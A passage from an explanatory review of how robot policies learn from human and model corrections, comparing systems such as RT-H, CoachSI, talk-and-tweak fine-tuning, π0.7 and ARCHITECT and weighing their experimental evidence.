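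*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a closer parallel from surgery, combines a high-level policy with a low-level policy that moves surgical tools. Two of YAY Robot's developers worked on it. The high-level policy writes an instruction for the current step and a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and outputs a flag that determines which one the low-level policy receives. Its training includes a stage of online fine-tuning on language, which the developers call "HL Dagger". In a test on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, the complete system clipped and cut the necessary structures on all eight without human help.

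That result doesn't measure the effect of the language fine-tuning, which requires a separate comparison with a version trained without it. *SRT-H* (2025) also used about 18,000 demonstrations recorded on more than 30 other gallbladders. Some of them showed how to recover after the tools had deliberately been put in a bad position, so the robot had other ways of learning to correct itself. Eight successes in eight trials are also consistent with a true success rate as low as 68%.

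### Tasks that nobody corrected

Belkhale and colleagues tested RT-H on the same eight tasks on which people had corrected it. YAY Robot's results also come from the three tasks that people had corrected. So neither study shows whether the robot learned something general, such as how to recover from a missed grasp, or only what to do at particular points in those tasks.

Training RT-H on corrections for one task may also help with others, because different tasks share the same language motions and many begin with a similar reach and grasp. A robot that has learned to move its arm up before grasping a jar lid might also do so with another container. But errors could also transfer. If the corrections made RT-H too likely to predict "close gripper", it could get stuck in any task that involves picking something up.

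For tasks outside the corrected set, Belkhale and colleagues relied on offline measures, which compare the model's predictions with recorded data. These measures stayed stable after the training, and the team saw no sign that RT-H had lost its other abilities. This makes a broad loss unlikely but can't rule out failures on individual tasks. The oatmeal task got worse despite stable offline measures. Expert recordings don't show a robot waiting with a packet in its gripper, so a model can predict them well and still get stuck in that situation.

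A simple test would be to correct the robot on four tasks and run it on the other four before and after training. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) uses a similar design in a user study. Each participant works on two related tasks, standing a cup upright on a table and standing a box upright on a shelf. In some conditions, the robot starts the box task with what it learned from corrections on the cup task. The researchers can then measure whether those corrections reduce failures and human effort on the new task. Their system stores the lessons in a written skill file and generates a new policy from it, so even a strong result wouldn't show that corrections stored in a high-level policy's weights carry over in the same way.

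## Can corrections also improve the motor skills, and can a model give them instead of a person?

YAY Robot and the best version of RT-H used corrections to update the high-level policy, so they became better at choosing commands but no better at carrying them out. Researchers have also used corrections to change the weights of the low-level policy, and have written them into a file that a language model reads before the next attempt. In some of these systems, a model gives the corrections instead of a person.

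### Turning words into motor actions

To train a low-level policy on a correction, a system needs a motor action for the policy to copy, and "move a bit to the left" doesn't contain one. OLAF, the system from *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023), uses a large language model to translate the person's words into new action labels, then trains the policy on them. In simulation and on real hardware, this improved performance by 20.0% on average over a policy that had only imitated demonstrations. But the language model needs the robot's state as text, and someone has to write a prompt for each task.

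In RACER, which Dai, Lee and colleagues presented in 2025, a model gives the corrections. According to *CoachSI*, RACER uses failures that an expert has corrected to train both a supervising vision-language model and a policy that follows language. After training, the robot still depends on guidance from the supervising model, but no longer on a person.

### A physical correction with a phrase attached

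In the "talk-and-tweak" method from *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), corrections start with movement instead of words. A person corrects the arm with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller for moving the gripper, and a program then writes a phrase to match the movement.

The program adds up the gripper's movement over five time steps, or half a second. If the total along an axis exceeds 1 mm, the phrase includes that direction. A hypothetical correction of 4 mm to the right, 2 mm forward and 0.5 mm down would become "move right and forward". The program ignores rotation and the gripper's opening and closing.

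Each correction helps to train two networks. The primary actor is the low-level policy. It converts random numbers, called noise, into an action, and different noise can produce a different action. It learns directly from the person's movements. The refinement actor learns which noise makes the primary actor move as the phrase describes. It outputs the average μ of the distribution from which the system draws the noise w:

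w ~ N(μ(s, l), K²I)

Here, s is what the robot senses, l is the phrase, and K sets how widely the noise varies. Without a phrase, the noise has an average of zero and the primary actor behaves as usual. The phrase therefore selects among movements that the primary actor can already produce.

The robot had to stand a bolt upright, pick it up and insert it into a partly hidden slot, all with millimetre precision. It began with 20 demonstrations per task, then practised by reinforcement learning, with a person stepping in when necessary. Each figure below comes from 25 trials.

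| Method | Stand upright | Pick up | Insert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the person's corrections (HG-DAgger) | 28% | 28% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning, primary actor only | 88% | 96% | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning, both actors | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The middle row is the best evidence of improved motor skills, because that version had no refinement actor and couldn't receive phrases during the tests. An operator was allowed to give phrases while the version with both actors was tested, so its perfect scores may partly reflect live help. The results also don't separate the benefit of the person's corrections from that of practice.

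Imitation alone worked poorly here, as it did when Belkhale and colleagues trained RT-2 on teleoperated corrections. Physical corrections seem more useful when the robot can also learn from whether its own attempts succeed.

Skills stored in the low-level weights may not carry over to another robot. Jin and colleagues trained a policy on one robot arm. It succeeded in every trial on that arm but failed every trial on a second one, mainly because the installation and background were different. Training on both arms together brought the success rate to nearly 100% after 47 minutes.

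### A model that names the next step

*CoachSI* doesn't need a person to give corrections. Researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago had found that policies could perform single skills but got stuck when a task combined several. In simulated kitchens, a policy called OpenWAM succeeded in 79.2% of single-skill tasks, and a VLA called Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in 86.2%. On longer tasks, both sometimes stalled, which meant going 320 time steps without progress. When the researchers let the stalled policies continue, 97% of the attempts made no progress in the next 320 steps either.

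In CoachSI, a frozen vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, acts as a coach. Suppose that the task is to put a croissant in a pan and then turn on the stove to warm it:

1. The coach receives three camera views, the task instruction and a list of the task's steps. The croissant is still on its plate, so the coach selects "Pick the croissant from the plate and place it in the pan."
2. This sentence replaces the task instruction, and the policy outputs its next chunk of actions, a short sequence that it predicts all at once. The coach outputs no actions itself.
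3. The coach chooses again after every chunk. Once the croissant is in the pan, it selects "Turn on the front right burner of the stove." When every step is complete, it restores the task instruction.
4. If the attempt succeeds, the system keeps the images and actions but replaces all the coach's sentences with the original task instruction. It discards failed attempts.
5. The policy trains on these recordings, mixed with four times as many samples from human demonstrations.
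6. In a new kitchen, the robot receives only the task instruction and works without the coach.

The coach has an easier job than a person who must find their own words, because the list of steps already exists. The simulator also determines which attempts succeeded. On a real robot, a person or another model would have to judge that.

### Did the coach's words make the difference?

To test the effect of the words alone, the researchers restored 500 stalled situations from 15 tasks and continued each one under different instructions. Supplying the correct next step, from a program with access to the simulator's internal records, made the policies 4.6 times as likely to complete that step within 320 time steps, a gain of 10.5 percentage points.

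Together, these two figures imply a rise from about 3% to 13%. The correct words helped, but most continuations still failed to complete the next step in that time. *CoachSI* concludes that the policies had the skill to continue but failed to identify the next step. This may be true of many stalls, but the experiment demonstrates it for only a minority. An arm stuck in an awkward position, for example, may need more than the right command.

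Two controls, run on 228 of the situations, support the claim that the content of the instruction matters. Rewording the task instruction made little difference, a gain of 1.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.0). Giving the correct next step did 9.4 points better than rewording. Naming the wrong step made success at the whole task less likely than leaving the instruction unchanged. The ECoT correction experiment had no such control.

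### What remained after the coach was gone

The researchers then trained OpenWAM on the coached successes and tested it on 18 longer tasks in kitchens it had not seen. Each row below covers 1,080 episodes.

| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 47.4% |
| Original policy with the coach giving live instructions | 41.9% |
| Trained on additional human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Trained on its own successes without a coach | 51.9% |
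| Trained on coached successes, coach using images | 56.8% |
| Trained on coached successes, coach using a written description of the scene | 59.3% |

The four policies were trained on the same amount of data with the same procedure, so the comparison is fair. The best version of CoachSI beat training on uncoached successes by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 4.0 to 10.7. A second training run with a different random seed brought the average lead down to 5.5 points, so the lead in that run was only about 4 points.

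The policy probably gained more from the coached successes because they included situations that it couldn't handle alone. About a third of the 694 coached successes started from positions where the policy had failed without the coach. Training also tended to improve the policy more on tasks with more coached successes from such positions.

Success rates rose on 14 of the 18 tasks, but unevenly. The rate rose from 18.3% to 70.0% for filling a kettle and from 41.7% to 86.7% for heating a mug. These two tasks account for about 45% of the total improvement, and the other 16 gained about 7 points on average.

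The live coach was harmful overall, even though it rescued 28.7% of the episodes that the policy failed by itself. The formula that Kwon and colleagues use for the net effect of a correction shows how much it must have broken:

−0.055 = 0.526 × 0.287 − 0.474 × β

Solving for β gives about 0.43, so the coached robot failed roughly 43% of the episodes that it had completed alone. Some of these might have failed on a second attempt even without the coach, but the net loss suggests that the coach, which chose an instruction 43 times per episode, often redirected a robot that was doing well. Training avoids most of this harm because it keeps only the successful attempts. A coach can therefore produce useful training data even if it is too unreliable to direct the robot live.

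### Why the robot's own movements helped this time

Both RT-H and CoachSI trained on movements the robot made while following corrections. RT-H gained less from corrections when its training included those movements. Much of the difference between the two systems' results probably comes from how each labelled the movements, though this is an inference, since CoachSI doesn't discuss RT-H's result.

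RT-H saved each movement with the phrase that had produced it, so training on the pair could teach the model little it didn't already do. CoachSI pairs the movement with the original task instruction, on which the policy had often gotten stuck. The policy can then learn to respond to the whole task with movements it previously made only when given a single step.

A comparison in CoachSI supports this. A policy trained with the coach's sentences as labels, instead of the restored task instruction, succeeded in 51.7% of episodes. That is 7.6 percentage points lower than the policy trained with the restored instruction, and almost the same as one trained on uncoached successes.

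CoachSI also has some protection against copying poor movements. OpenWAM has one part that predicts future video frames and another that uses information from the first to produce actions. CoachSI trains only some layers of the video part and freezes the action part, so the result isn't evidence of better motor skills. The policy became better at determining what should happen next, which is the job of the high-level policy in a system such as YAY Robot.

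In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy's movements on imperfect examples. The policy, also called π0.7, is a VLA from Physical Intelligence with about 5 billion parameters. Its training data includes attempts by earlier models, even failed ones, and recordings in which people intervened. Each attempt is labeled with its length, and people also score its quality from 1 to 5 and mark the segments where the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

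Without the labels, π0.7 did worse at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It also did worse without the earlier models' attempts, so the robot-made movements were useful too. In a separate experiment on folding T-shirts and shorts, adding lower-quality human demonstrations without labels could harm the policy, but performance kept improving when the added demonstrations were labeled.

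A low quality score might also have kept RT-H from learning its tiny movements at the jar lid. The person's judgement would then improve the motor skill through a score rather than a language instruction.

### Coaching a commercial robot by voice

π0.7 can also learn from people's spoken instructions. In this case, the lesson goes into a separate high-level policy, as it does in YAY Robot. The announcement of the model, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), describes a robot learning to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. When given only the overall instruction, the robot completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with commands such as "open the air fryer".

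After several coached attempts, the company trained a high-level policy on the person's commands. This policy could then direct the robot through the task without a person, and the company collected no additional teleoperated demonstrations. Unlike YAY Robot's high-level policy, this one receives its own earlier commands as well as the camera images and the task.

Ai and colleagues tried this on five tasks and report that the robot performed about as well alone as it did with a person coaching it. YAY Robot found something similar on bag packing, but in Ai and colleagues' tests the robot was learning tasks for which nobody had deliberately collected demonstrations.

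Even so, the robot needed relevant skills before anyone could coach it. Earlier models in the same family did very poorly when people gave them step-by-step instructions for new appliance tasks, because they couldn't follow the instructions well enough. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found that π0.7's training data included two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, as well as related data from a public dataset. The robot may have combined what it learned from these with other skills, but it's hard to say how much of the task was new.

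Physical Intelligence also uses the word "coaching" for physical corrections. For an earlier model, π*0.6, an expert took over by teleoperation when the robot made a mistake. The company notes that such training depends on the person's ability to step in at the right time and demonstrate a good recovery. Verbal coaching still requires good timing, but the robot makes the movements itself.

### Saving a correction in a file

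*A Few Words Go a Long Way* stores corrections in files rather than in a policy's weights. Its system, ARCHITECT, uses the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write a program for each task. The program calls ready-made tools that detect objects, find grasps and plan movements. When an attempt fails, a person explains what to change, and the language model turns the explanation into a skill file. The system loads all the saved files before it writes the next program.

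In one case, a person told the robot to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf, and not to let go too early. The resulting file covers placing any object on a surface of uncertain height. It includes code that lowers the gripper by up to 25 cm, stops when the force on it reaches about 5 newtons, opens it and moves it away. The file also explains when to use the method and what can go wrong. People can read such a file to check whether the model understood the correction, which is much harder with a change to a neural network's weights.

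Six people tested whether corrections for standing a cup on a table would help with standing a pasta box on a shelf. On the box task, the robot needed an average of 4.67 corrections per trial when it started without files and 0.83 when it started with the files from the same person's cup task. With those files, three of the six people didn't have to correct it at all. The reported p-value is 0.036, fairly good evidence of reduced effort for such a small study.

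The researchers also ran the box task with nobody correcting the robot. The robot failed for all six participants without the files and succeeded for four of them with the files. This is encouraging, but if the files made no difference, all four changes would still go in the same direction about one time in eight. The two tasks are also similar, since both involve grasping an upright object and setting it down gently.

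More corrections may have helped. The robot succeeded for all three people who had given at least two corrections on the cup task, but for only one of the three who had given a single correction. If the robot happened to grasp the cup well, the person had no reason to comment, so the library contained no advice for a bad grasp later.

The files improve how the program uses its tools but don't change the tools themselves. Poor grasps remained ARCHITECT's most common failure because they came from a ready-made grasp generator. A correction can tell the program to grasp a cup by the rim, but it can't make the generator better at finding grasps there.

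### People and models as correctors

ARCHITECT also directly compares corrections from a person with corrections from a model. For each of eight tasks, an expert watched up to five attempts and gave a correction during each one. The researchers then tested the final program ten times. In another version, a vision-language model gave the corrections instead.

The programs succeeded in 65 of 80 trials with the expert's corrections and 30 of 80 with the model's. The ten trials of each task used the same final program, so the number of tasks is more informative than the number of trials. The expert's corrections led to better results on six tasks and equal results on the other two. If the source of the corrections made no difference, all six differences would favor the same source about one time in 32.

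The model seems to have done much better in CoachSI. On 261 stalled situations, the model coaching from camera images alone achieved 91% of the gain from a program that always gave the correct next step. However, CoachSI did not test people as coaches. Its coach also only had to choose from a list of steps, while ARCHITECT's model had to work out why an attempt had failed and how to change the program.

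A model has difficulty correcting the robot when the cause of a mistake isn't visible in the images. If the depth camera misjudges the height of a shelf, the robot may release a box too far above it. A person in the room can see the gap at once, while the model has to infer it from pictures. People also know how objects behave, so they can tell the robot to close its gripper slowly to stop a baseball from slipping.
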